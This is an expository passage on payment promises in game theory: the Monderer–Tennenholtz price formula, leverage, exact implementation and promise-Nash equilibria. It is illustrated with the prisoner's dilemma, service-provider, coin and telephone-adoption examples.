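In a finite game, implementing an outcome $z$ means making $z_i$ a dominant strategy for each player $i$. Every dominated strategy is dominated by some undominated one, so if $z_i$ is player $i$'s only undominated strategy, it dominates all the others.

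### Two agents and two service providers

The game with a fast and a slow service provider is Monderer and Tennenholtz's opening example of an outcome that costs nothing. These are both agents' payoffs, with Agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 uses fast | Agent 2 uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 uses fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1 uses slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The agents' total payoff is highest, at 10, when they use different providers. It is 6 when they share the fast provider and 4 when they share the slow one. Both ways of splitting up are Nash equilibria, but each agent prefers the one where it gets the fast provider. No strategy is dominated, so agents who avoid only dominated strategies could end up at any of the four profiles.

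With the two promises of 10 described earlier, one to Agent 1 if both use the fast provider and one to Agent 2 if both use the slow one, the modified game is:

| | Agent 2 uses fast | Agent 2 uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 uses fast** | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **Agent 1 uses slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

The fast provider is now strictly dominant for Agent 1 and the slow one for Agent 2, so they use different providers. The outsider owes nothing, because both promises of 10 fall due only if an agent plays a dominated strategy. Eidenbenz and colleagues compare such promises to insurance. Agent 1 can choose the fast provider without worrying that Agent 2 will choose it too.

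The outsider has also decided which agent gets 6 and which gets 4. Swapping the two agents' roles in the promise would reverse the split, and the outsider would again pay nothing.

Promises of 10 are larger than necessary, since just over 1 is enough for Agent 1 and just over 4 for Agent 2. The excess would matter if the agents could make side deals. With the promise of 10, sharing the fast provider brings them 16 in total, 6 more than splitting up, so Agent 1 could pay Agent 2 to use the fast provider and the outsider would have to pay. With the smaller promises, sharing a provider brings them only a little over 7 or 8 in total, less than the 10 they get by splitting up, so they wouldn't gain from such a deal. Monderer and Tennenholtz left collusion for later work.

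### The price formula

For a finite game in which every player has at least two strategies, Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that the price of a profile $z$ is

$$k(z) = \sum_{i} \max_{x_i} \big[ U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z_i, z_{-i}) \big].$$

Each term is the most that player $i$ could gain by deviating alone from $z$. It is never negative, because the maximum includes $x_i = z_i$, where the gain is zero. The price therefore depends only on the payoffs at $z$ and at the profiles that differ from it in one player's strategy.

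The proof has two halves. One shows that no promise can cost less. If $V$ implements $z$, then $z_i$ dominates every other strategy $x_i$ in the modified game, so it must pay at least as much as $x_i$ when the others play $z_{-i}$:

$$U_i(z_i, z_{-i}) + V_i(z_i, z_{-i}) \;\geq\; U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) + V_i(x_i, z_{-i}) \;\geq\; U_i(x_i, z_{-i}).$$

The last step holds because promised payments are never negative. Rearranging gives

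$$V_i(z_i, z_{-i}) \;\geq\; U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z_i, z_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } x_i,$$

so the payment to player $i$ at $z$ is at least that player's largest gain from deviating. Adding this up over the players gives $k(z)$.

The other half constructs a promise that costs exactly this much. For each combination $x_{-i}$ of the others' strategies, let

$$d_i(x_{-i}) = \max_{x_i} \big[ U_i(x_i, x_{-i}) - U_i(z_i, x_{-i}) \big]$$

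be the amount by which $z_i$ falls short of player $i$'s best response. The outsider offers player $i$ nothing for strategies other than $z_i$. For $z_i$, the offer is

$$V_i(z_i, x_{-i}) = \begin{cases} d_i(z_{-i}) & \text{if } x_{-i} = z_{-i}, \\ d_i(x_{-i}) + \delta & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\delta$ is any positive amount. If the others play $z_{-i}$, then $z_i$ is now as good as any alternative. If they play anything else, it is better than every alternative by at least $\delta$. So $z_i$ is dominant for every player, $z$ is the only profile of undominated strategies, and the outsider pays the sum of the $d_i(z_{-i})$, which is $k(z)$.

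Monderer and Tennenholtz's printed version of this promise adds the extra amount to the shortfall at $z_{-i}$ in every case. This works only if the extra amount is large enough to cover any bigger shortfall elsewhere. In the running prisoner's dilemma, it would offer a player 2 plus the extra amount for cooperating with a defector, where the shortfall is 3, so cooperation would become dominant only if the extra amount were more than 1. The error does not affect the price, because none of these offers has to be paid at $z$.

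Dominance requires a strict advantage in at least one case, and the outsider saves money by creating that advantage away from $z$. In an example from *Game Implementation*, one player needs a payment of 1 at the desired profile. The other is indifferent between two strategies whatever the first player does, so an offer of 0.1 is enough to make the desired one dominant. The outsider pays 1.1 if it offers the 0.1 at the desired profile, but only 1 if it offers the 0.1 at a profile where the first player does something else. The theorem requires players to have at least two strategies because, if the others had no alternative to $z_{-i}$, the outsider would have to create any strict advantage at $z$ itself.

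### What cooperation costs in the prisoner's dilemma

In the running example, each player could gain 2 by deviating from mutual cooperation, so its price is 4. The table gives the price of every profile.

| Target profile | Row's gain from deviating | Column's gain from deviating | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only Row cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Only Column cooperates | 0 | 3 | 3 |
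| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Promising each player 2 for cooperating with a cooperator and 3.10 for cooperating with a defector makes cooperation weakly dominant and achieves the price of 4.

A flat payment to each cooperator would be easier to explain but would cost at least 6, because it would have to cover the larger shortfall of 3.

The price of 4 is also less than the gain to the players, whose total payoff rises from 6 under mutual defection to 14 under mutual cooperation. An outsider who valued the players' payoffs as much as money would find the promise worthwhile.

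### An infinite game where the formula fails

Monderer and Tennenholtz extend the formula to infinite games in which payoffs vary continuously with the strategies and each strategy set is compact, so any limit that strategies in the set approach is also in the set.

A strategy can be the only undominated one without being dominant. In one example, Player 1 can either name any number strictly between 0 and 1 and receive it, or choose a special strategy that pays 0.5 or 10 depending on what Player 2 does. Every number is dominated by a larger one, but no number dominates the special strategy, because none can pay 10. The special strategy is therefore the only undominated one, but it is not dominant, because naming 0.9 is better when the special strategy pays 0.5.

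Now suppose that Player 2 has a dominant strategy, against which the special strategy pays 0.5. The only profile of undominated strategies then gives Player 1 a payoff of 0.5, and the outsider does not need to promise anything to bring it about. But Player 1 could gain almost 0.5 by naming a number close to 1, so the formula gives a price of 0.5 instead of zero. The proof fails because it assumes that a player's only undominated strategy must be dominant. If Player 1 could also name 1 exactly, that number would be undominated too, and the outsider would have to pay to eliminate it.

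### Nash equilibria cost nothing

The terms in the price formula are never negative, so they add up to zero only if each is zero. That happens exactly when no player can gain by deviating alone. A profile therefore has a price of zero if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium.

In the original game, each player has a reason to play their part in the equilibrium only if they expect the others to play theirs. The outsider's promise gives them a reason to do so whatever they expect, because it compensates them if the others deviate. Since everyone then has a reason to play the equilibrium, the outsider doesn't have to pay. *Game Implementation* generalises the result from single profiles to sets of strategies.

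The outsider can select a bad equilibrium as cheaply as a good one. It can even be one in which every player uses a strategy that all the alternatives dominate, as in the game from Bonanno's textbook where the player who names the lower number receives that number minus 1, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 1. Suppose that an outsider promises a player who names 1 the amount $y - 1$ if the other names a larger number $y$. Against $y$, any other choice pays less than $y - 1$, because a player has to name a number below $y$ to receive anything at all. If the other player names 1, every choice pays zero. Naming 1 is now weakly dominant. Both players name 1 and get nothing, and the outsider pays nothing. (The payoffs in this game have no upper limit, so the theorem does not cover it, but the comparison can be made directly. The outsider's possible liability has no upper limit either.)

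### Strict dominance and ties

A free promise makes the players' equilibrium strategies strictly dominant if the equilibrium is strict, meaning that every player would lose by deviating alone. Otherwise it makes them only weakly dominant. In a strict equilibrium, each player's strategy is already strictly better when the others play theirs, and the promised payments make it strictly better in all other cases. No payment is due when everyone plays the equilibrium, so strict dominance costs nothing, as in the game with two service providers.

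If a player could deviate from the equilibrium without losing anything, a promise that costs the outsider nothing at the equilibrium can make the player's strategy only weakly dominant, because it leaves that tie in place. To make the strategy strictly dominant, the outsider has to pay the player some positive amount at the equilibrium, but the amount can be as small as the outsider likes. In the game of naming numbers, a penny for each player when both name 1 would be enough.

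The same is true of a profile that is not an equilibrium. Paying exactly the price leaves each player who could have gained by deviating indifferent between staying and making the best deviation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cost of 4 makes cooperation weakly dominant for both players, and 4.02 makes it strictly dominant. The extra 0.02 is trivial, but relying on weak rather than strict dominance may require a significantly different assumption about the players. At 4, a player who is certain that the other will cooperate has no reason to prefer cooperating, whereas at 4.02 even that player gains a penny by cooperating.

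Segal described both steps in a footnote to *Contracting with Externalities* (1999), five years before the journal version of Monderer and Tennenholtz's paper. Segal studied a principal who makes offers to many agents, each affected by what the others accept. One application is a corporate takeover in which the bidder offers to buy the shares only if every shareholder sells. If the principal promises large payments to agents who accept when someone else refuses, accepting becomes weakly dominant. Slightly raising what the agents receive when everyone accepts makes it strictly dominant.

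Suppose three shareholders each have one share, worth 10 now and 14 after a takeover. The raider offers 10 a share on condition that all three sell. If anyone refuses, the takeover fails and the shares are still worth 10. Each shareholder ends up with 10 whatever they do, so any combination of answers is an equilibrium, including three refusals. The raider then promises 1 to anyone who accepts when someone else refuses. A shareholder who accepts now gets 11 instead of 10 if another refuses, and 10 either way if the others accept. Raising the price to 10.01 makes accepting strictly better in that case too. The raider pays 30.03 for shares that will be worth 42, and the shareholders get almost none of the increase, although all three are following a strictly dominant strategy.

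Segal thought such schemes unrealistic when there are many agents, because the principal can't predict exactly how many will accept. An offer may get lost in the post, or an agent may have died. If each of 100 shareholders has an independent 1% chance of failing to respond, the chance that all of them respond is only about 37%. The principal would then owe the payments for accepting when someone else does not in almost two cases out of three. The scheme is sure to cost nothing only if no one ever departs from the profile by accident.

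### Earlier guarantees that cost nothing

Economists used promises of this kind before anyone had a general formula for them. In *Adoption externalities as public goods*, Dybvig and Spatt (1983) studied people who each decide whether to adopt something that becomes more useful as others adopt it, such as the telephone or a standard unit of measurement. One equilibrium is better for everyone than all the others, and Dybvig and Spatt concluded that a government may be able to help even if it is not allowed to make any transfers in equilibrium.

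Dybvig's Nobel Prize lecture, *Multiple Equilibria* (2023), describes the remedy as a guarantee of a minimum number of adopters. Suppose that ten people can each buy a telephone for 3, and that a telephone is worth 1 to its owner for every other person who has one. If everyone buys, each gains 6. If only one person buys, that person loses 3. Everyone buying and no one buying are therefore both equilibria. Now suppose the government guarantees each buyer the benefit of at least four other subscribers and will pay the difference if there are fewer. A buyer then gains at least 1 whatever the others do, so buying is strictly dominant. Everyone buys, and the government pays nothing because each buyer has nine other subscribers to call.

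Dybvig contrasts this with the economist Jeffrey Rohlfs's 1974 suggestion of a discount for early adopters, which has to be paid even when the plan succeeds. In the example, the first buyer would need a discount of more than 3, the second more than 2 and the third more than 1, because each can count on only the earlier buyers. A fourth would need a small discount too, bringing the total to a little over 6. Unlike the guarantee, the discounts would also require each buyer to rely on the earlier ones having bought.

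Deposit insurance works the same way. In the model of bank runs that Dybvig developed with Douglas Diamond, a bank lends out money that its depositors can withdraw at any time. If depositors expect a run, they all rush to withdraw before the money runs out. If they don't, only those who need cash withdraw, and the bank is sound. Insurance removes the reason to join a run, and without a run no one has to claim on the insurance.

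The guarantee has to cover the whole loss a player fears. Dybvig recalls the failure of the American bank Continental Illinois, where deposit insurance was capped and many uninsured depositors withdrew their money. The regulators then insured most of the deposits after the event, so they bore the cost of full insurance but got only part of the benefit. In terms of the price formula, the cap left a shortfall uncovered at some profiles away from the desired one. Promised payments at those profiles cost nothing only if they are large enough to keep players from reaching them.

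Monderer and Tennenholtz also cite similar examples in Spiegler's *Extracting interaction-created surplus* (2000), a paper on intermediaries and exclusivity contracts. Their contribution was to show that the device works for every Nash equilibrium of a finite game with at least two strategies per player, and to calculate exactly how much it costs to implement any other outcome.

A payment promise can also prevent adoption. If someone promised each person who goes without a telephone slightly more than they would have gained by buying one, going without would become dominant. No one would buy a telephone, and since no one would have gained by being the only buyer, the promiser would owe nothing.

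### Comparing the price with the benefit

Knowing the price of a profile does not settle whether it is worth paying. Eidenbenz and colleagues therefore define the *leverage* of a profile, which compares the players' total payoff with what it would have been without the promise and subtracts the cost. Let $U(z)$ be the sum of the players' own payoffs at $z$, and let $X^*$ be the set of profiles of undominated strategies in the original game. For a benevolent promiser, the leverage of $z$ is

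$$U(z) - k(z) - \max_{x \in X^*} U(x),$$

or zero if this is negative, since the promiser can always do nothing. In the running prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only profile in $X^*$, so mutual cooperation has a leverage of $14 - 4 - 6 = 4$. A profile with one cooperator has a total payoff of 9 and a price of 3, which leaves a leverage of zero.

A malicious promiser wants to make the players worse off. Eidenbenz and colleagues define the malicious leverage of $z$ as

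$$\min_{x \in X^*} U(x) - U(z) - 2k(z),$$

again with zero as the minimum. The cost counts twice because the promiser loses the money and the players, whom the promiser wants to harm, receive it.

Their example of the two bank robbers illustrates both measures. These are both prisoners' payoffs, in years avoided out of a possible four:

| | Other stays silent | Other testifies | Other confesses |
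|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Testify** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Confess** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without any promise, testifying is dominant, and the two prisoners avoid two years in prison between them. Their boss, Al Capone, wants both to stay silent, which would save them six. Each could gain one year by testifying against a silent partner, so the price of getting both to stay silent is the value of two years, which is what Capone pays under the promise described earlier. His men then serve two years in total instead of six. After subtracting the payments, he counts a net gain of two years for the gang, so the leverage is $6 - 2 - 2 = 2$.

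The police want both prisoners to confess. Mutual confession is a Nash equilibrium, so its price is zero. The prisoners then avoid no years, the worst possible total for them, and the malicious leverage is $2 - 0 - 0 = 2$. Mutual confession is not a strict equilibrium, so the free promise makes confessing only weakly dominant. Promising to take one day off each sentence if both confess would make confessing strictly dominant.

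"Malicious" describes the effect on the players and is not a moral judgement. Eidenbenz and colleagues point out that a promiser who harms the players may be justified, as the police may be in this example.

The malicious measure counts both what the players receive and what the promiser spends, but the benevolent measure counts only the spending. If Capone valued the robbers' compensation as much as they do, it would cancel out his expense, and the gang's total gain would be four years instead of two. The benevolent measure suits a promiser who cares about the players' original payoffs but regards the payments as money lost.

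Leverage also doesn't measure the benefit of helping players coordinate. Its baseline, the outcome without a promise, is the best profile in $X^*$ if the promiser is benevolent and the worst if the promiser is malicious. Eidenbenz and colleagues show that a profile already in $X^*$ therefore has no leverage of either kind. In the game with two service providers, all four profiles are in $X^*$, so the promise that keeps the agents apart has zero leverage. Yet without it, the agents might have shared the slow provider and received 4 in total instead of 10.

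A promise costs nothing only if its target is a Nash equilibrium, and it has leverage only if the target lies outside $X^*$. A promise can therefore have leverage at no cost only if its target is a Nash equilibrium containing a weakly dominated strategy, as mutual confession does.

Eidenbenz and colleagues propose another measure, which uses the average total instead of the best or worst, for players who know only their own payoffs and choose at random among their undominated strategies. In the game with two service providers, the four totals are 6, 10, 10 and 4, which average 7.5. Sending the agents to different providers then has a leverage of 2.5, still at no cost.

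## Keeping a whole set of strategies undominated

When a promiser would accept any of several profiles, the price formula for a single profile can overstate the expense, because it includes payments to players for giving up strategies the promiser would have accepted.

### Why several outcomes can cost less than one

In the following game, two players, Row and Column, can each show heads, show tails or stay out. If both show a coin, Row wins 10 when the coins match and Column wins 10 when they differ. If both stay out, each gets 5.

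| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails | Column stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Row shows tails** | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row stays out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

Suppose the promiser wants both players to show a coin and doesn't mind who wins. Getting any single one of the four acceptable profiles costs 10, because the loser could gain 10 by turning the coin over. For example, to get heads from both players, the promiser has to pay 10 to Column for not switching to tails.

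If any of the four profiles will do, the promiser can leave the payoffs in that contest unchanged and offer 6 to a player who shows a coin when the other stays out. If Column shows heads, shows tails or stays out, Row then gets 10, 0 or 6 respectively from heads, and 0, 0 or 5 from staying out. Staying out is now dominated for Row, and likewise for Column. The promiser owes money only if someone stays out, so the promise costs nothing.

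Eidenbenz and colleagues give a two-player game with four acceptable profiles. A promise that leaves only one of them possible costs 11, whichever one it is, while a promise that leaves more than one possible costs 2. They add that the difference can be arbitrarily large. In exchange for the lower cost, the promiser gives up some control, since the players may reach any of the remaining profiles. The cost of a promise is therefore the largest total payment due at any of them.

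### Rectangular target sets

Dominance is a matter of one player's strategies at a time. If two of Row's strategies and two of Column's are undominated, all four pairings are possible. The undominated profiles of a game therefore always form a *rectangular* set, which consists of every combination of some set of strategies for each player:

$$O = O_1 \times O_2 \times \dots \times O_n.$$

In the payoff table of a two-player game, the cells of such a set form a rectangle once the chosen rows and columns are next to each other. Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues therefore call these sets convex in *Manipulation in Games*.

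The target in the coin game is rectangular. The earlier game with a fast and a slow service provider has a target that isn't rectangular, "the agents use different providers". This target contains only the two profiles in which the agents split up, but if both providers stayed undominated for both agents, the agents could also end up sharing one. The promiser can implement the target by choosing one of the two splits, but no promise can keep both possible and rule out sharing.

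Target sets below are rectangular unless otherwise stated. Player $i$'s *wanted* strategies are those in $O_i$, and the rest are unwanted.

### Implementation and exact implementation

An implementation has to make every unwanted strategy dominated. It may leave some wanted strategies dominated too, as long as each player has at least one undominated wanted strategy. An *exact* implementation must also ensure that every wanted strategy is undominated. If one of them was dominated in the original game, the promised payments have to make it undominated. The two kinds of implementation are the same for a single profile, because a player's only wanted strategy must be undominated once all the others are dominated.

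Monderer and Tennenholtz introduced exact implementation because they expected its price to be easier to compute. They assumed that every player has at least one unwanted strategy and that no wanted strategy dominates another. The second assumption removes much of the difficulty, and later work dropped it.

Exactness can be expensive, as this game illustrates:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
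| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 5, 0 |

Suppose the promiser wants Row to play Top and accepts either strategy from Column. The cheapest implementation makes Left dominate Right. The promiser offers Column 0.1 for playing Left when Row plays Bottom, and offers Row 5 for playing Top when Column plays Right. Top then dominates Bottom, because it gives Row 1 instead of 0 against Left, and both give 5 against Right. The players choose Top and Left, and the promiser pays nothing.

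In an exact implementation, Right has to stay undominated. Row still needs an offer of 5 for playing Top against Right, but Column may now play Right, so the promiser may have to pay, and the cost of exact implementation is 5. When the promiser leaves Column more choices, Row needs a reason to play Top in more situations.

Every exact implementation is also an ordinary one, so the ordinary price is never higher than the exact price. A promiser who needs only an ordinary implementation can pick any rectangular set inside the target and implement that set exactly, so the ordinary price is the lowest exact price among those sets.

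### An example with three strategies

*Game Implementation* exists in two versions, a full one from 2022 and a shorter one in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in 2023. The full version of *Game Implementation* includes the following game, shown here with the strategies renamed:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **B** | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The promiser wants Row to play A or C and Column to play Left. In the original game, A dominates C, and A and B are undominated. Column's two strategies always tie, so neither dominates the other.

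To eliminate B, the promiser offers Row 1 for playing A against Left. A then gives Row 2 against Left and 1 against Right, while B gives 2 and 0, so A dominates B. To eliminate Right, the promiser offers Column 0.1 for playing Left against B. Row will not play B, so this second promise is never paid and the total cost is 1. It would have been 1.1 had the offer been for playing Left against A.

This implementation is not exact, because A still dominates C. One more offer puts that right. If the promiser also offers Row 0.5 for playing C against Right, the modified game is:

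| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **B** | 2, 1.1 | 0, 1 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 1.5, 0 |

C is now Row's best response to Right, so nothing dominates it. A still dominates B, and Left still dominates Right. Column will not play Right, so the promiser will not pay the 0.5, and the cost is still 1. No implementation can cost less, because B gives Row 2 against Left, and neither A nor C can match that without a payment of at least 1.

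### The rescue construction

*Game Implementation* turns this kind of offer into a general method. A combination of the other players' strategies is *off-target* if at least one of those strategies is unwanted. In a two-player game, player $i$'s off-target combinations are the other player's unwanted strategies. Offers at these combinations cost nothing once the promise has made the unwanted strategies dominated.

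The construction starts from a promise $V$ that implements the target but may leave wanted strategies dominated. It assigns each wanted strategy of player $i$ its own off-target combination, where that strategy will be the unique best response. Let $M$ be a number larger than any payoff in the original game. The new promise offers nothing for unwanted strategies. For a wanted strategy, it keeps $V$'s offer at every target combination. At off-target combinations, it raises the strategy's original payoff to $M + 1$ at the strategy's own combination and to $M$ at all the others.

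As an illustration, suppose that whatever Column does, Row gets 3 from A, 2 from B and 1 from C. The promiser wants Row to play A or B and Column to play Left, so Centre and Right are off-target for Row. A gets Centre as its own combination and B gets Right. With $M = 4$, Row's payoffs become:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| **B** | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

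A no longer dominates B, because B is better against Right. C is still dominated. The offers range from 1 to 3, and none of them has to be paid if Column plays Left.

The proof that the method always works has three steps.

- **Wanted strategies are undominated.** At its own combination, a wanted strategy pays $M + 1$, every other wanted strategy pays $M$, and unwanted strategies pay less than $M$. A strategy that is the only best response to some combination cannot be dominated, even by a mixture.
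- **Unwanted strategies are dominated.** Under the old promise, some wanted strategy dominated each unwanted one. At target combinations that wanted strategy keeps its old payoff, while the unwanted one gets no offer and so pays no more than before. At off-target combinations the wanted strategy pays at least $M$, which is more than the unwanted one can pay.
- **The cost is the largest total that $V$ offered anywhere in the target.** The new promise makes the same offers to wanted strategies there.

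That largest total can exceed the cost of $V$ itself. Some target profiles may have been unreachable under the old promise, so large offers at those profiles cost nothing until the rescue makes them reachable. In the game with Top and Bottom, for example, the offer of 5 to Row was free only because Column would not play Right.

### How many off-target combinations are needed

Each wanted strategy needs its own off-target combination, so there must be enough of them to go round. *Game Implementation* calls a game *equitable* if, for every player $i$,

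$$|O_i| \;\leq\; |X_{-i} \setminus O_{-i}|.$$

The left side is the number of the player's wanted strategies, and the right side is the number of off-target combinations the player may face. The condition depends on the target as well as the game, so the conference version of *Game Implementation* describes the results as holding for a large class of "problem instances", where the full version has "games". The conference version also writes the same condition more compactly.

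If two players each have ten strategies and the same number of wanted ones, the condition holds when that number is at most five. The condition is much easier to satisfy with more players. With three such players and nine wanted strategies each, a player faces 100 combinations of the others' strategies. Of these, 81 are in the target and 19 are off-target, which is more than enough for nine wanted strategies.

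The condition is sufficient, but a game that *Game Implementation* uses for another purpose shows that it is not necessary. The game is a counterexample to an earlier algorithm by Eidenbenz and colleagues for finding the exact price. Each player has two strategies, here called High and Low:

| | Column plays High | Column plays Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays High** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Row plays Low** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

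High strictly dominates Low for both players. The target includes both of Row's strategies but only High for Column, so the promiser has to make Row's Low undominated. The algorithm looks for unwanted strategies that are still undominated. It finds none, because Column's Low is already dominated, so it reports a cost of zero without checking whether the wanted strategies are undominated. It promises Row the same very large sum for either strategy when Column plays Low, so High keeps its advantage of 1 and Row's Low is still dominated.

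The reported cost is nevertheless correct. Suppose the promiser's only offer is to pay Row 1.1 if both players play Low. If Column plays High, Row gets 2 from High and 1 from Low. If Column plays Low, Row gets 1 from High and 1.1 from Low. Both of Row's strategies are now undominated, while Column's High still dominates Column's Low. The promiser pays nothing because Column will not play Low. Any offer above 1 works. At exactly 1, Row's High would still dominate, because Row's two strategies would only tie when Column plays Low.

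The counting condition fails here for both players. Row has two wanted strategies but only one off-target combination, and Column has one wanted strategy and no off-target combination. Row's High is already better than Low against High, so it stays undominated without a combination of its own. Column's High also stays undominated without one.

The same reasoning applies to other games, where one off-target combination per player is always enough, however many wanted strategies there are. For each wanted strategy, the promiser adds up the payoffs at all the target combinations, including any payments there. The promiser then chooses the offers at one off-target combination so that adding the payoff there gives every wanted strategy the same total. If one wanted strategy pays more than another at one of these combinations, it must pay less at a different one, so neither dominates the other.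 At any further off-target combinations, the promiser can make all the wanted strategies pay the same amount. If the common total and this amount are large enough, every wanted strategy also pays more than every unwanted one at off-target combinations.

If each player has at least one unwanted strategy, as Monderer and Tennenholtz assumed from the start, then every player has an off-target combination, so a rescue is free.

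A rescue can cost money if there are no off-target combinations. Suppose the promiser wants all four profiles of the running prisoner's dilemma to be possible. Cooperation then has to be undominated for both players, and any offer might have to be paid. The promiser could offer each player just over 2 for mutual cooperation, at a total cost of just over 4. It is cheaper to offer Row just over 2 for cooperating with a cooperator and Column just over 3 for cooperating with a defector. Only one of these offers can fall due at a time, so the promiser pays at most just over 3.

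### Whether players would use a rescued strategy

An exact implementation makes a strategy undominated without necessarily giving players a good reason to choose it. In the game with High and Low, let $p$ be the probability that Row gives to Column's playing High. With the offer of 1.1, Low is better for Row by 0.1 if Column plays Low and worse by 1 if Column plays High, so Row should choose it only if

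$$0.1(1 - p) \geq p, \quad \text{or} \quad p \leq \tfrac{1}{11}.$$

But Low is strictly dominated for Column. A Row player who is sure that Column will avoid dominated strategies will choose High, however large the offer is.

In iterated elimination, the first round deletes all the unwanted strategies and, with them, every off-target combination. The rescue offers then have no effect, and a strategy that depended on them becomes dominated again. In the example with A, B and C, once Centre and Right are gone, A yields 3 against Left and B yields 2, so A dominates B.

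Heads and tails in the coin game don't have this weakness. After staying out is eliminated, each is still the best response to one of the other player's remaining choices, so both survive any number of rounds of elimination. A promiser who wants a strategy to remain a serious option should therefore check how it performs when everyone else uses wanted strategies. If it is dominated in that case, only payments that the promiser might have to make can change that.

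### When a target set costs nothing

A single profile has a price of zero exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. *Game Implementation* extends the idea to sets. A rectangular target $O$ is a *promise-Nash equilibrium* if, for every player $i$ and every unwanted strategy $x_i$, there is a wanted strategy $o_i$ such that

$$U_i(o_i, o_{-i}) \;\geq\; U_i(x_i, o_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } o_{-i} \in O_{-i}.$$

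For each unwanted strategy, there is a wanted one that is at least as good whenever the other players keep to the target. If the target contains only one strategy per player, this is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The set of four profiles in which both players show a coin also meets the condition, although none of the four is a Nash equilibrium. Against heads or tails, staying out gives a player 0, and both heads and tails give at least 0.

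For each unwanted strategy, the same wanted substitute must do at least as well against every target combination. In the earlier table, Row gets 4 from Top against Left and 0 against Right, 0 and 4 from Middle, and 3 against both from Bottom. Suppose Top, Middle and both of Column's strategies are wanted. Row's best response is always a wanted strategy, but the condition fails because neither Top nor Middle is as good as Bottom in both columns. To make Bottom dominated, the promiser has to offer Row a payment of 3 for playing Top against Right or for playing Middle against Left, and may have to pay it.

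If a target is a promise-Nash equilibrium, a simple promise implements it for free. The promiser offers each player a large sum for playing any wanted strategy at any off-target combination, and nothing else. Each unwanted strategy has a wanted substitute that is, by assumption, at least as good when the other players all play wanted strategies and no offers apply. When any other player plays an unwanted strategy, the large sum makes the substitute strictly better. The substitute therefore dominates the unwanted strategy, so the players stay within the target, where the promiser owes nothing.

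(If a player has no off-target combinations, an unwanted strategy may tie with its substitute everywhere. The promiser then has to break the tie with a payment inside the target. That payment can be as small as the promiser likes, so the price is still zero.)

For the converse, *Game Implementation* starts from a promise $V$ that implements the target at no cost. Some undominated strategy $o_i$ in the target dominates the unwanted strategy $x_i$ in the modified game. Since the cost is zero, no payment is due when player $i$ plays $o_i$ and the others play any target combination $o_{-i}$. It follows that

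$$U_i(o_i, o_{-i}) = U_i(o_i, o_{-i}) + V_i(o_i, o_{-i}) \;\geq\; U_i(x_i, o_{-i}) + V_i(x_i, o_{-i}) \;\geq\; U_i(x_i, o_{-i}),$$

so $o_i$ is the substitute that the definition requires.

### The scope of the zero-cost result

*Game Implementation* states that a target "can be implemented with cost 0" if and only if it is a promise-Nash equilibrium. Both versions of the paper word the theorem the same way, but only the full version gives the proof. Zero cost means that no payment is due at profiles of undominated strategies. To show that a zero-cost target is a promise-Nash equilibrium, the proof must conclude that no payment is due at any target combination, and this step requires every wanted strategy to be undominated. That condition defines exact implementation, and ordinary implementation does not guarantee it.

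The game with Top and Bottom is a counterexample to the theorem as worded. The target, which is Top for Row and both strategies for Column, is not a promise-Nash equilibrium, because Row gets 5 from Bottom and 0 from Top when Column plays Right. Yet the promise described earlier implements the target at no cost by making Right dominated. It offers Row 5 when the players choose Top and Right, a profile inside the target that they will not reach.

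A target can be implemented in the ordinary sense at no cost exactly when it *contains* a rectangular set that meets the condition. If a promise implements the target at no cost, the profiles that remain undominated form such a set, because the promise implements that set exactly. Conversely, a promise that implements a smaller set also implements any target containing it. In the game with Top and Bottom, the smaller set is the single profile of Top and Left, which is a Nash equilibrium. The corrected test also works for targets that are not rectangular, such as the two ways of using different service providers.

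For exact implementation, the condition is always necessary. It is also sufficient if each player has an off-target combination, because the promiser can then make dominated wanted strategies undominated for free. If a player has no such combination, the condition may not be sufficient. Suppose again that A pays Row 3, B pays 2 and C pays 1 whatever Column does, but that all three of Column's strategies are now wanted. Row's wanted strategies, A and B, meet the condition because A is always better than C. Keeping B undominated would still cost at least 1, because the players might reach any profile at which the promiser could offer the money.

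The proof also works only if promises are never negative. *Game Implementation* defines a payment promise as any real-valued function, which would allow fines. With the earlier fine of 4 for defecting, for example, mutual cooperation in the running prisoner's dilemma would have a cost of zero but would be neither a Nash equilibrium nor a promise-Nash equilibrium.

Checking whether a given target is a promise-Nash equilibrium takes little work, but looking for a suitable set inside the target can take far longer. Suppose two players have ten strategies each, of which five are wanted. The check compares each of a player's five unwanted strategies with five possible substitutes against the other player's five wanted strategies, which takes at most 125 comparisons per player. A target with five wanted strategies per player contains 961 rectangular sets to search, and one with twenty per player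 contains more than a trillion. In general the search is NP-hard, even for two players. *Mechanism Design by Creditability* (Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues, 2007) had earlier described an efficient way for a "bankrupt" promiser to decide whether strategy profiles can be implemented at no cost.

*Game Implementation* suggests using the concept to study morality. Suppose the target set contains exactly the moral strategies. If it is a promise-Nash equilibrium, it is self-enforcing, because no one gains from an immoral strategy while everyone else behaves morally. A more permissive code can be harder to sustain. In the game with Top and Bottom, a code that requires Top and Left is self-enforcing, but one that also lets Column play Right is not, because Row would then sometimes do better by breaking it.

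## How hard it is to find the cheapest promise

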